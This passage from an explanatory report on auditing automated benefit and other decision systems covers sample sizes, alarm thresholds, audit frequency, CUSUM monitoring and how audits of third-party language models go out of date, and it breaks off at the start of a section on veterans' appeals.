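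Arslan then had the auditors start with refusals and with decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected trait. With no extra capacity, coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7%. The share of biased outcomes caught also rose, from 56.2% to 79.2%, but that increase could be due to chance. In the main experiment, the audited system produced only 70 biased outcomes, and Arslan tested only one fairly old model, GPT-4o-mini.

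The finding that overload doesn't reduce the quality of reviews may not apply to people, who, unlike a model, can hurry when the queue is long. The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court had granted all 92. Lack of time is an obvious possible reason, though it may not be the only one.

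The benefits agency faces the same choice with its 167 hours, which are enough for 1,000 ten-minute reviews or 5,000 two-minute ones. If two minutes isn't long enough to open the payslip, the 5,000 reviews would probably correct fewer errors, though they would look better in an annual report.

### What AI help adds

AI can also make each review quicker. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks a debt case against the legal requirements and links each recommendation to quotes or tables in the court filings. In an experiment simulating the court's work, they gave 66 law students real case files and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a specific fact.

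If the same time saving applied at the benefits agency, its 167 hours would cover about 1,350 reviews instead of 1,000. The assistant also introduced some errors. Students caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that others had judged correctly without help. Links to the evidence make checking easier, but reviewers still have to read the evidence. The experiment lasted four hours, so it didn't test whether people would check less carefully after months of mostly good advice.

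Several US states already use risk scores to choose SNAP cases for review. Arizona, for example, has experts check high-risk cases before the decision is final, according to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated what would happen if AI also flagged specific discrepancies for reviewers, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. States can avoid paying a share of benefit costs by keeping their payment error rate below 6%. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above that rate in the simulation, 19 fell below it with AI flags alone, 25 with risk scores alone and 26 with both. Where risk scores reached the target both with and without AI flags, using them without flags typically took about seven times as much review time.

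Chohlas-Wood simulated AI flags using errors that state auditors had already recorded; no AI system read a case file. The simulation assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be correct. A reviewer was assumed to spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors. Without a flag, she would spend ten minutes checking one part of a case, such as earnings, with a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. These assumptions account for much of the sevenfold cost advantage. It fell to 2.5 times when Chohlas-Wood raised the 50% chance to 90%, and rose to 14 times when checks without flags took twice as long.

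The simulated AI also couldn't flag income from a job the applicant had never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. That is why AI flags alone failed to bring Massachusetts below the 6% threshold. Risk scores succeeded because they can direct a reviewer to a suspicious case even when the file shows no discrepancy. Neither method addresses wrongful refusals here, because the data cover only households that received benefits, so a state could use both to get below the threshold and still turn away as many eligible families as before.

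## How large an audit sample must be

The number of claims an audit needs depends on what the agency wants to find out. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 claims has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong decision. The same sample may be too small to show that the error rate has doubled, or that most errors affect one small group.

The benefits agency's auditors check 300 of 20,000 claims a month, and the faulty update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%.

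### Finding at least one error

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about 0.05, so the auditors have a 95% chance of finding something.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, rearranges the formula to get a sample size. In the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), examiners choose an error rate *p* that they want to rule out and a confidence level *C*, and then calculate

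*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 1% and 95% confidence, this gives 299 after rounding up.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same calculation to audits of whether staff understand their company's work. They propose these audits because AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Independent auditors would question staff about selected pieces of work to check that somebody understands them. If staff would fail on 25% of the work, 17 audits give a 99% chance of at least one failure.

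The table combines their figures with the OCC's. The 50% entry for a 1% error rate and the 95% entry for a 25% error rate come from the same formula.

| Share of cases that are wrong | 50% chance of finding one | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

These numbers apply only if auditors choose cases at random and one failure doesn't make another more likely. If the benefits agency's auditors took all 300 claims from one office to save time, they would miss a fault at another office.

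The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 300 is about as informative for 2 million claims as for 20,000, so an agency that reports auditing "1.5% of decisions" tells readers little. At that rate, an agency with 400 claims a month would audit six, and if 1% of its decisions were wrong, it would have about a 6% chance of finding an error in that month's audit.

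Finding one error is a useful signal only if errors should be very rare. Bodkin and colleagues treat a single failure as a reason to look more closely, but under that rule the benefits agency would do so in 95% of normal months.

### When auditors find no errors

Suppose the auditors find no errors in 300 claims. The measured error rate *p* is then zero, so the usual formula for the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), also gives zero, as if the agency had proved that its software never makes mistakes. The National Academies describe the same problem in audits of financial accounts, where a sample often contains no errors.

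If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as just under 1%. This upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the error rate *p* at which a sample of 300 would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors, found by solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n* for a sample of *n* cases with no errors.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it for samples above 30 and asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

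An audit that finds no errors in 300 claims is thus compatible with about 200 wrongful decisions a month, the normal number at this agency. To lower the bound to 20 a month, or 0.1%, the auditors would need to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors.

The upper bound rises with each error the auditors find. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an accountants' guide, gives an upper bound of 1.6% for one error in 300, 2.6% for three and 4.0% for six. In a typical month the auditors find three errors, so they can't rule out as many as 520 wrongful decisions.

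Organisations often compare the sample's error rate directly with the limit they have set, without calculating an upper bound for the true rate. The OCC gives an example in which examiners want to show that no more than 10% of loans break a bank's policy. They check 29 loans and find two violations. The sample's rate is 6.9%, which is below the limit, but the upper bound for the true rate is 20.16%.

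### Setting an alarm

To detect a rise in errors, the agency must decide in advance how many will trigger an investigation. It expects three errors in a normal month and nine after the faulty update, but chance can produce six in either case. The table gives the probabilities for several thresholds. The last column shows the audit's detection power, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when the fault is present.

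| Errors in 300 that trigger an alarm | False alarm in a normal month | Alarm when 3% of decisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 95% |
| 6 or more | 8% | 89% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 80% |
| 8 or more | 1% | 68% |

Setting the alarm at seven is reasonable if an investigation is expensive. The agency will then investigate a healthy system in about one audit in 30 and miss the faulty update in one in five. If it can investigate cheaply, for example by having a programmer look at five files for a common cause, it should set the alarm at five or six.

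Smaller faults are much harder to detect. If the update raises the error rate to 2% instead of 3%, the number of people wronged still doubles from 200 to 400 a month, but only 39% of audits find seven or more errors. Auditing 1,000 claims, with an alarm at 17 errors, would detect this fault about 78% of the time, and the risk of a false alarm would stay roughly the same.

From October 2027, US states will have to pay 5% of benefits under SNAP, the food aid programme, if their measured payment error rate is at least 6%. The share rises to 10% at an error rate of 8% and to 15% at 10%, with a temporary exemption for the states with the highest rates. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, compared these bands with the precision of the audits. In fiscal 2023, the number of cases behind each state's rate ranged from 155 in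 Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin. The average standard error was about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval was 4.4 points wide, while the bands from 6% to 8% and from 8% to 10% are each only 2 points wide.

Illinois had a measured rate of 9.91%. Treating that as the state's true rate, Bauer and Schanzenbach calculated that a new sample would have a 51% chance of putting it in the 10% band and a 46% chance of putting it in the 15% band. The state could improve its work and still pay more because of chance variation in the sample.

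An older SNAP penalty, still in force, uses the lower end of the confidence interval instead. This protects states from being penalized because of an unlucky sample, but it also lets some states with high true error rates escape the penalty. No cut-off avoids both problems with samples this small.

Audit results tend to be less reliable when a system is close to the permitted limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested auditors who keep sampling until they can tell whether a gap between groups exceeds the limit. When the true gap was close to the limit, they often needed many samples and could run out of budget without an answer. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings. In one comparison, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts for which the limit lay inside the confidence interval changed,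 while none of the other 43 did. An auditor whose interval includes the limit should report the result as unsettled.

### Small groups

Suppose a fault affects only claimants with an unusual type of employment contract. They make 5% of claims, or 1,000 a month, and 10% of the decisions about them are now wrong. Everyone else's error rate stays at 1%. Each month there are 100 wrong decisions in the group and 190 outside it, so the overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.45%.

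The auditors' 300 claims include about 15 from the group, of which one or two were wrongly decided. About one audit in five will include none of the group's wrongly decided claims. An audit finds the seven errors needed to raise the alarm 15% of the time, so the fault could easily last for months.

The agency can do much better with the same number of reviews by oversampling, which means drawing more cases from a group than its share of the total. The auditors draw 100 claims at random from the group and 200 from everyone else. They investigate if they find at least four errors in the first sample or six in the second.

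| | 300 drawn from everyone | 100 from the group, 200 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm in a normal month | 3% | 3% |
| Alarm when the fault affects only the group | 15% | 99% |
| Alarm when everyone's error rate rises to 3% | 80% | 71% |

Being almost certain to detect a fault that leads to wrong decisions for a tenth of the group seems worth losing nine percentage points of power to detect a general fault.

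On average, the auditors would find ten errors in the group and two elsewhere. With the Horvitz–Thompson weights, each error in the group counts as 10 and each of the others as 95, so the estimated error rate is (10 × 10 + 2 × 95) / 20,000, or 1.45%. Pooling the two samples without weights would overstate the rate as 12 in 300, or 4%.

Oversampling works only for groups someone has thought to list, and each added group requires more reviews. Reviewing 100 claims from each of 20 groups would take 2,000 reviews a month, and the chance of a false alarm in at least one group would be about 31% even if nothing were wrong.

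Sometimes a group stands out only after the audit. In another OCC example, examiners check 31 loans from three sales channels and find two violations, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. Five loans are far too few to support a conclusion about that channel, and some channel will always look worst by chance. The examiners could draw a new sample from that channel alone.

Even if an auditor examines every decision about a very small group, there may be too few to establish a disparity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how many refusals a group must have before an auditor can call its refusal rate significantly high. If 30% of all applicants are refused, a group of ten needs at least six refusals. If 90% are refused, an auditor can't establish a disparity in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is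 refused.

Auditors therefore often set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* required 100 records in each group to compare approval rates, and also at least 30 positive and 30 negative outcomes to compare error rates. Even so, one comparison between racial groups used 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in the other. Several records from one patient usually contain less information than the same number from different patients, so a benefits auditor should count people as well as claims.

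An agency that leaves small groups out of its report should say which ones. Otherwise readers may assume that the auditors checked those groups and found no problem. For these groups, reviewing individual decisions may be the only practical protection.

### Errors that auditors miss

All these calculations assume that auditors recognise every wrong decision in the sample, which a formula for sample size can't guarantee. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard for auditors of US companies, notes that evaluating a sample concerns whether errors are proportionately represented in it, not how the auditor treats them.

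If auditors recognise only a share *s* of the errors they see, they measure an error rate of *s* × *p*. If the agency's auditors recognise half, they report 0.5% instead of 1% in a normal month, and 1.5% instead of 3% after the faulty update. Their chance of finding at least seven errors in 300 claims after the update then falls from 80% to 17%. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the true rate is 2%, or 400 people a month, instead of 1%.

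If auditors are equally likely to miss every kind of error, a larger sample can make up for the misses. Dividing the sample size *n* by *s*, the share of errors the auditors recognise, roughly restores the original power, so auditors who recognise half of the errors need 600 claims instead of 300.

Auditors can also count correct decisions as errors. If they do this for a share *f* of correct decisions, the measured rate becomes *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*). If *s* is 50%, *f* is 0.5% and the true rate *p* is 1%, the auditors would report a rate of almost exactly 1%. However, they would have missed half of the real errors, and about half of the errors they listed would be correct decisions.

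A larger sample doesn't help with errors that the auditors' method cannot detect. Suppose they check only that each file is complete, with a payslip, a calculation and a letter to the claimant. The claim in which the software read £1,700 instead of £1,200 passes because the payslip is there. For this kind of error *s* is zero, so the auditors would find none even if they checked all 20,000 files. They might also mark a correct award as an error because a signature was missing.

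Deciding the claim again from its evidence takes much longer. SNAP's auditors interview recipients again and spend about nine hours on each case, according to an official estimate cited by Bauer and Schanzenbach. At that pace, 300 claims would take 2,700 hours, or 18 full-time reviewers for a month. The agency's claims may be simpler, but it would still be tempting to use a checklist instead. If money is short, deciding 100 claims again properly is better for finding wrongful decisions than checking that 1,000 files look complete.

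Even careful examiners miss a lot. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), what examiners found in the IRS's random tax audits implied $145 billion a year in unpaid individual income tax from underreporting. When the IRS adjusted statistically for what they had missed, the estimate rose to $278 billion. By that estimate, examiners found about half of the unpaid tax. The adjustment is uncertain, and the IRS had not studied why its examiners missed so much.

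Auditors may also have reasons not to find errors. States carry out the first round of SNAP audits on their own work, and for years the federal government paid bonuses for low error rates. In *Statement of Gil Harden*, Harden (2017) told the Senate that the agriculture department's inspector general had found that some states hired consultants who helped them remove errors from the results. One consultant's advice included discouraging recipients from cooperating, so that the state could drop their cases, and giving extra scrutiny only to cases in which the auditors had found an error. The inspector general's staff checked 60 state audits and judged 27 to be unsupported, questionable or inaccurate. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle allegations over such practices.

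If these states had audited ten times as many cases in the same way, their estimates would have been more precise but just as biased. The inspector general recommended that the department consider having federal staff or an unaffiliated contractor do the audits instead.

### Choosing the sample size

An agency can choose *n* in the following order:

1. Define a wrong decision and decide how auditors will recognise one. For benefit claims, they should decide the case again from the original evidence, without seeing the first answer.
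2. Choose the smallest fault that the audit must detect, in people as well as percentages. At the benefits agency, this might be a rise from 1% to 3%, which wrongs another 400 people a month.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate and detection power, such as 3% and 90%.
4. Try a value of *n*. Find the lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable, then calculate the power. If it is too low, try a larger *n*. For the benefits agency, 500 claims with an alarm at ten errors give 3% false alarms and 93% power.
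5. Estimate *s* by planting known errors among the auditors' cases, and divide *n* by it. If auditors recognise 80% of errors, the agency needs 625 claims. At an hour each, they would occupy about four full-time staff.
6. Repeat the calculation for each group that needs its own alarm.
7. Record the sample size and thresholds before drawing any claims. Auditors who have already found ten errors will be tempted to move the alarm to eleven.

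A spreadsheet with a binomial function is enough for step 4. Free software can also help. The function in PracTools' *Sample sizes for an attribute sample in an audit* finds how many cases are needed when a few errors are acceptable, but the user still has to check the false alarm rate separately.

Few rules prescribe a sample size. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, which governs the yearly audits of large online platforms, leaves it to the auditors. They must choose the size without interference from the platform, consider groups such as minors where appropriate, and justify the choice in their report. They must also set the threshold for a significant deviation before they start testing.

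An agency that can afford to audit only 300 claims should still do the calculation and publish the result. Its managers would then know that the audit misses a tripling of errors one time in five and a doubling about three times in five, and they could decide whether to pay for a larger sample or more frequent audits.

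## How often to audit

An audit of 300 claims has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefits agency's faulty update, but the update adds 400 wrongful decisions each month before the audit takes place. A long interval between audits can therefore do more harm than a small sample.

### From interval to exposure

Exposure is the number of extra wrongful decisions made between the start of a fault and its detection. To estimate it, we first need the average delay.

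Suppose the agency audits every *T* months and each audit has detection power *q*. If the fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the next audit is on average *T*/2 months away. The agency needs 1/*q* audits on average to get an alarm, and each one after the first adds another *T* months. The average delay is therefore

*T*/2 + *T* × (1/*q* − 1) = *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2).

Engineers use the same formula to decide how often to sample a production line, as Ho (2023) explains in *Shewhart control chart*. For the agency, *q* is 79.7%, the unrounded power of a 300-claim audit that raises an alarm at seven errors. Multiplying the delay by 400 gives the exposure.

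| Audits of 300 claims | Average delay | Average exposure | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 9.0 months | 3,620 | 3% |
| Every quarter | 2.3 months | 905 | 12% |
| Every month | 0.75 months | 300 | 33% |

Annual audits would leave an average exposure of 2,400 even if auditors never missed the fault, because the average wait for an audit would still be six months. Quarterly audits leave much less exposure even with the imperfect test, but they require 1,200 reviews a year instead of 300.

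Some cases are much worse than the average. One time in five, the first annual audit misses the fault, which then lasts more than a year and produces over 4,800 wrongful decisions.

The formula assumes that the fault starts suddenly, stays the same size and lasts until an audit finds it. It also assumes that each audit samples only current decisions. If the auditors sample from the whole previous month, their first sample after the update may include decisions made before it, so detection takes a little longer. Finally, the formula assumes that misses happen by chance, so the next audit may find a fault that the last one missed. If the auditors use the same mistaken rule as the software, *q* is zero and they won't find the fault however often they audit.

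Finally, the formula assumes that the agency stops the fault as soon as it draws the sample. If deciding the claims again and repairing the software takes a month, exposure rises by 400 under every schedule. That adds 11% to exposure under annual audits but more than doubles it under monthly ones. An agency that already audits every month may gain more from working faster than from auditing every two weeks.

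More frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit has a 3.3% chance of a false alarm, the agency should expect one about every 30 years with annual audits and every two and a half years with monthly audits. This calculation assumes that the results are independent. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that without independence, the guaranteed average wait for a false alarm is about half as long, or 16 audits instead of 30. Auditors should therefore draw a new random sample each time instead of returning to the same claimants.

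### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the agency can afford only 300 reviews a year. It can do them all at once or spread them out, a choice that statisticians have studied for decades. Weiler (1952), in *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, derived a formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. For the agency's error rate, we can compare the options directly:

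| Reviews in a year | Errors in one sample that trigger an alarm | Power of each audit | Average exposure | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of 300 | 7 | 80% | 3,620 | 3% |
| One sample of 300 | 5 | 95% | 2,670 | 18% |
| Four samples of 75 | 3 | 39% | 2,460 | 15% |
| Twelve samples of 25 | 2 | 17% | 2,130 | 27% |
| Twelve samples of 25 | 3 | 4% | 10,300 | 2% |

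Moving from one sample with an alarm at seven errors to twelve samples with an alarm at two seems to prevent about 1,500 wrongful decisions, but much of that improvement comes from accepting more false alarms. The agency could prevent about 950 without splitting the sample by investigating at five errors instead of seven. Four samples of 75 do slightly better than that on both exposure and false alarms, so splitting helps a little.

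Very small samples also leave the agency with a poor choice of thresholds. If it investigates whenever 25 claims contain two errors, it will have a false alarm in about one year in four. If it waits for three errors in one sample, the average fault will last nearly 26 months.

The agency can still estimate the annual error rate if it spreads the reviews out. At the end of the year it can pool the twelve samples and estimate the rate about as precisely as it could from one sample of 300 drawn from the whole year.

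### Keeping a running total

One error in a monthly sample of 25 means little, but one error every month for six months is suspicious. Judging each sample separately would miss that pattern, so the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method carries a running total from one sample to the next. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), Page proposed the method in 1954, and people now use it to detect changes in machine-learning systems as well as in factories.

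Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, give a simple version:

*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ₋₁* + *xₙ* − *m* − *k*).

Here *Sₙ* is the total after sample *n*, *xₙ* is the number of errors in that sample and *m* is the number expected when the system is working normally. The allowance *k* is usually half the rise the agency wants to detect, as Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*. In 25 claims, the agency expects 0.25 errors normally and 0.75 after the faulty update. The rise is 0.5, so *k* is 0.25, and the agency subtracts *m* + *k*, or 0.5, from the total each month.

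Suppose it investigates when the total reaches 3:

| Month | Errors in 25 claims | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.0 (alarm) |

No month had more than two errors, so an agency waiting for three in one sample would have done nothing.

The total never falls below zero. If it did, a good year could build up a large negative balance that a new fault would have to cancel before anyone noticed. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the method for surgeons monitoring their own complications, describes how good runs of operations can hide bad ones on charts that don't reset at zero.

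With the alarm set at 3, the agency has about a 4% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the total is at zero when the faulty update arrives, the alarm comes after about ten months on average, for an exposure of about 4,000. That is far less than the 10,300 from waiting for three errors in one monthly sample, but slightly more than the 3,620 from one annual audit of 300. Even with CUSUM, 25 reviews a month are too few to detect this fault quickly. Lowering the alarm to 2 cuts the exposure to about 2,500 but raises the yearly false alarm risk to 16%, much like the four quarterly samples.

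CUSUM has a clearer advantage when the fault is large. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the version with an alarm at 3 detects the change in about 1.6 months, while the annual audit takes six. The fault causes 1,800 extra wrongful decisions a month, so the agency would avoid nearly 8,000 of them without doing any more reviews.

Cordier and colleagues' version updates the total after every case, so nobody has to wait for the end of the month. When the chart is set to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, each error adds about 1.10 to the total and each correct decision subtracts about 0.02, so about 54 correct decisions cancel one error. The alarm threshold has to change too, because the total is on a different scale. They also adjust for the risk of each operation. A benefits agency could do something similar by expecting more errors in a month with many complicated claims. But if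 it treats a group's high error rate as normal, the chart will never raise an alarm about it.

### Faults that end before the audit

Some faults disappear before anyone looks for them. Suppose a programmer replaces the faulty update after six weeks for an unrelated reason. By then it has added about 550 wrongful decisions, and the people affected still need their money.

If the annual audit is a snapshot, its chance of falling within those six weeks is 6/52, or about one in nine. An audit during the fault may still miss it, so the overall chance of catching it is about 9%. Monthly audits of 300 claims would always include at least one snapshot during the fault and would catch it about 86% of the time.

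The auditors could instead draw their 300 claims from the whole year. About 35 would then come from the bad six weeks, but the other 265 would dilute the fault. The error rate for the year is only 1.23%, so the auditors would expect 3.7 errors instead of 3. Their chance of finding at least seven would rise from 3% to 8%. Looking at the six weeks separately wouldn't help much either, since 35 claims with a 3% error rate would contain about one error.

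A sample from the whole year is still better for estimating how many people the agency wronged in that year. To find a brief fault, the auditors need more cases from each short period. If complaints or a change log suggest which weeks were bad, the auditors can draw an extra sample from those weeks, even after the fault has ended.

### When audit results expire

Audit results go out of date when the system changes, and organisations that use another company's language model don't control when that happens.

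Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a fairness audit of language models over 13 months. The models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same and changed the founder's name and university to measure how much the models favoured people by gender, origin or education. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and ran the audit again in September and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

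By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models and a hosting company had withdrawn another from the service Facchini used. Facchini could still query only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under the same name. Its preference for founders from elite universities was about a fifth smaller, and a joint test of nine preferences showed that the overall pattern had changed. The evidence for each individual change was weaker, since none passed the strictest test alone. A repeat five weeks later detected no further change, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation. But Facchini repeated the test only once, and the 2025 responses didn't record which model had produced them.

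Every model favoured elite universities in every round, so the old audit's finding on the direction of the bias still held, but the bias had changed in size and form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, while its successor funded them 33 points more often. Yet among funded founders, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who measured only those amounts would have reported an improvement.

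Customers can't count on much warning of such changes. The notice periods Facchini found in providers' documents ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider gave three months instead of six. Google began sending requests for one model to its successor while keeping the old name. It announced this in a changelog, but customers couldn't see the switch in the model's responses. An annual bias audit, such as the one New York City requires for hiring tools, could therefore be out of date within weeks.

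Facchini recommends using a fixed version of a model where one is available, recording which version answered each request, and repeating the audit when a provider announces a change. Organisations should also keep the exact test questions so they can tell whether the model or the test has changed. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can avoid most of this problem by deciding when to update it.

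### Which changes need a new audit

Auditing after every small change would be expensive, so it would help to know which changes can safely go unaudited. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way to find out in advance for one property, the gap between two groups' approval rates. The model's owner gives the auditor labelled decisions from the current model and describes the kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor then identifies which of these would keep the gap roughly the same.

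The auditor needs more decisions if the owner wants to allow a wider variety of replacements. Halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number needed. If there is no limit on how complex the replacements can be, the method can't give any guarantee. Ajarra and Basu tested it on two small datasets by replacing a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 labelled decisions, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points on the reoffending data and 0.8 points on the student data.

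This method could make some repeat fairness audits unnecessary, but it wouldn't show that an update is safe for individual claimants. Suppose the agency's software approves 80% of one group and 70% of another. An update could refuse a hundred eligible people in each group and approve a hundred ineligible ones in their place. The gap would stay at 10 points, but 400 more decisions would be wrong. The method is also of little use to a customer whose provider won't disclose what the next model will be.

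### Fixed dates, changes and continuous monitoring

How often to audit is not settled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with over 250 participants for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. They list as open questions how often to monitor a system and whether to do so on set dates, after certain events, or both.

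Audits on fixed dates happen whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. They also make results easier to compare over time. Audits on unannounced dates are harder for an organisation to prepare for.

Auditing after each change schedules reviews when a new fault is most likely. Suppose the agency updates its software every three months and audits 300 claims one week after each update. If an update introduces the fault, the average exposure is about 400, compared with 905 for quarterly audits timed without regard to updates. The agency does the same number of reviews in both cases.

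It can do even better by testing the update before release. Suppose it runs the old and new versions on the same 20,000 past claims, and they give different answers on 400 because the new version gets those claims wrong. Auditors who review 20 of those 400 will find 20 errors before any claimant has lost money. This works best for software that always gives the same answer to the same claim. A language model may give different answers to the same claim, so some of the differences between versions will be noise. Comparing versions also can't reveal a mistake that both make.

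Changes other than new software should also trigger an audit. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for hospital laboratories, calls for an assessment after changes to scanners, tissue stains or workflow, and for revalidation if the assessment supports it. For a benefits agency, the equivalents include a new application form, a change in the law or a new supplier of income data.

But a system can get worse even if the agency changes nothing. For example, a large employer may redesign its payslips, and the software may misread the new layout. Such a change might never trigger an audit, so the agency still needs to schedule some audits on fixed dates.

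Continuous monitoring tracks the system between audits. A radiology programme described in *State of the AI* checks for technical failures every day and for changes in the data every week, because those changes are harder to see from one day to the next. Software can do much of this cheaply, but it usually can't determine whether a decision was right. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that when correct answers arrive late, monitoring the error rate is impractical, so people track indirect signals such as changes in the inputs or outputs.

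For the agency, one such signal is the refusal rate. If all 400 extra errors are wrongful refusals, the rate rises from the usual 20% to 22%. In a week's 4,600 decisions, that increase is about 3.4 standard errors, so the agency could notice it within a week or so without reviewing any claims. But if the update wrongly refuses 200 people and wrongly approves 200 others, the refusal rate won't change. The rate would also rise if more ineligible people applied, even if the software were working perfectly.

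Indirect signals work well for some changes and badly for others. In simulations by Zamzmi and colleagues, CUSUM detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), monitoring gave no reliable warning when the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. The monitoring covered 22 inputs, so some alerts appeared by chance even before anything had changed.

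Correct answers help only if they arrive in time. In the same simulation, a detector that used them never raised an alarm when they arrived a month late. This is unsurprising because the simulation lasted only about 33 days, but a real agency would face the same delay if it relied on the outcomes of appeals. It would get correct answers much sooner if auditors re-decided a small random sample of cases each week.

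| Approach | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Lasting faults, including those nobody expected | Short faults can start and end between audits |
| Audits after a change | Faults introduced by a known update | Nobody may notice or announce the change |
| Continuous monitoring | Large, sudden changes in inputs or outputs | Indirect signals can miss wrong decisions |

Most organisations would do well to test every known change, watch a few simple rates continuously and hold full audits on fixed dates. They then need to decide how far apart the audits can be.

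### Deriving the interval

The agency can reverse the exposure formula. Let *E* be the average exposure it is willing to accept from one fault, *d* the number of extra wrongful decisions a month and *L* the time in months that it takes to complete an audit and stop the fault. The longest acceptable interval is

*T* = (*E*/*d* − *L*) / (1/*q* − 1/2).

Suppose the agency accepts an average exposure of 1,000 and needs half a month to act. It should try several sizes of fault, because small ones do less harm each month but take longer to detect:

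| Error rate after the fault | Extra wrongful decisions a month | Power with 300 claims | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 39% | 2.2 months |
| 3% | 400 | 80% | 2.7 months |
| 10% | 1,800 | Almost 100% | About 3 days |

The smaller fault requires more frequent audits than the faulty update does. An audit every two months would cover both. At an hour per claim, these audits would take 1,800 hours a year, or one full-time reviewer. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 18%.

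This rule limits only the average exposure. If the agency wants to keep wrongful decisions from the faulty update below 1,000 in about 96% of cases, it must fit two audits into the available time, since the chance that both miss the fault is about 4%. The interval is then (*E*/*d* − *L*)/2, which is one month. The agency should also shorten the interval if it needs to catch faults that last only a few weeks.

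If *E*/*d* is smaller than *L*, the fault does too much harm before the agency can act, and no audit schedule is frequent enough. The 10% fault comes close, producing 1,000 wrongful decisions in about 17 days when the agency needs 15 days to respond. Here the agency should rely on daily monitoring and give someone the authority to switch the software off. If the extra errors were all wrongful refusals, the refusal rate would rise from 20% to 29%, which staff could see in the first day's figures.

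## Whether audits have caught individual wrongful decisions

A good audit schedule tells the benefits agency that its software has gone wrong, but nobody gets their money back just because the agency knows. For the people a system has wronged, an audit can have three different results:

- The auditors measure an error rate, and no decision changes.
- Someone corrects the wrong decisions in the sample.
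- The organisation goes on to find and correct wrong decisions outside the sample.

In a normal month the agency wrongs 200 people, and a sample of 300 claims includes about three of theirs. The first result helps none of the 200, the second helps about three, and the third could help them all. After any of the three, the agency could truthfully say that it had audited its decisions and found errors.

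### An experiment on veterans' appeals

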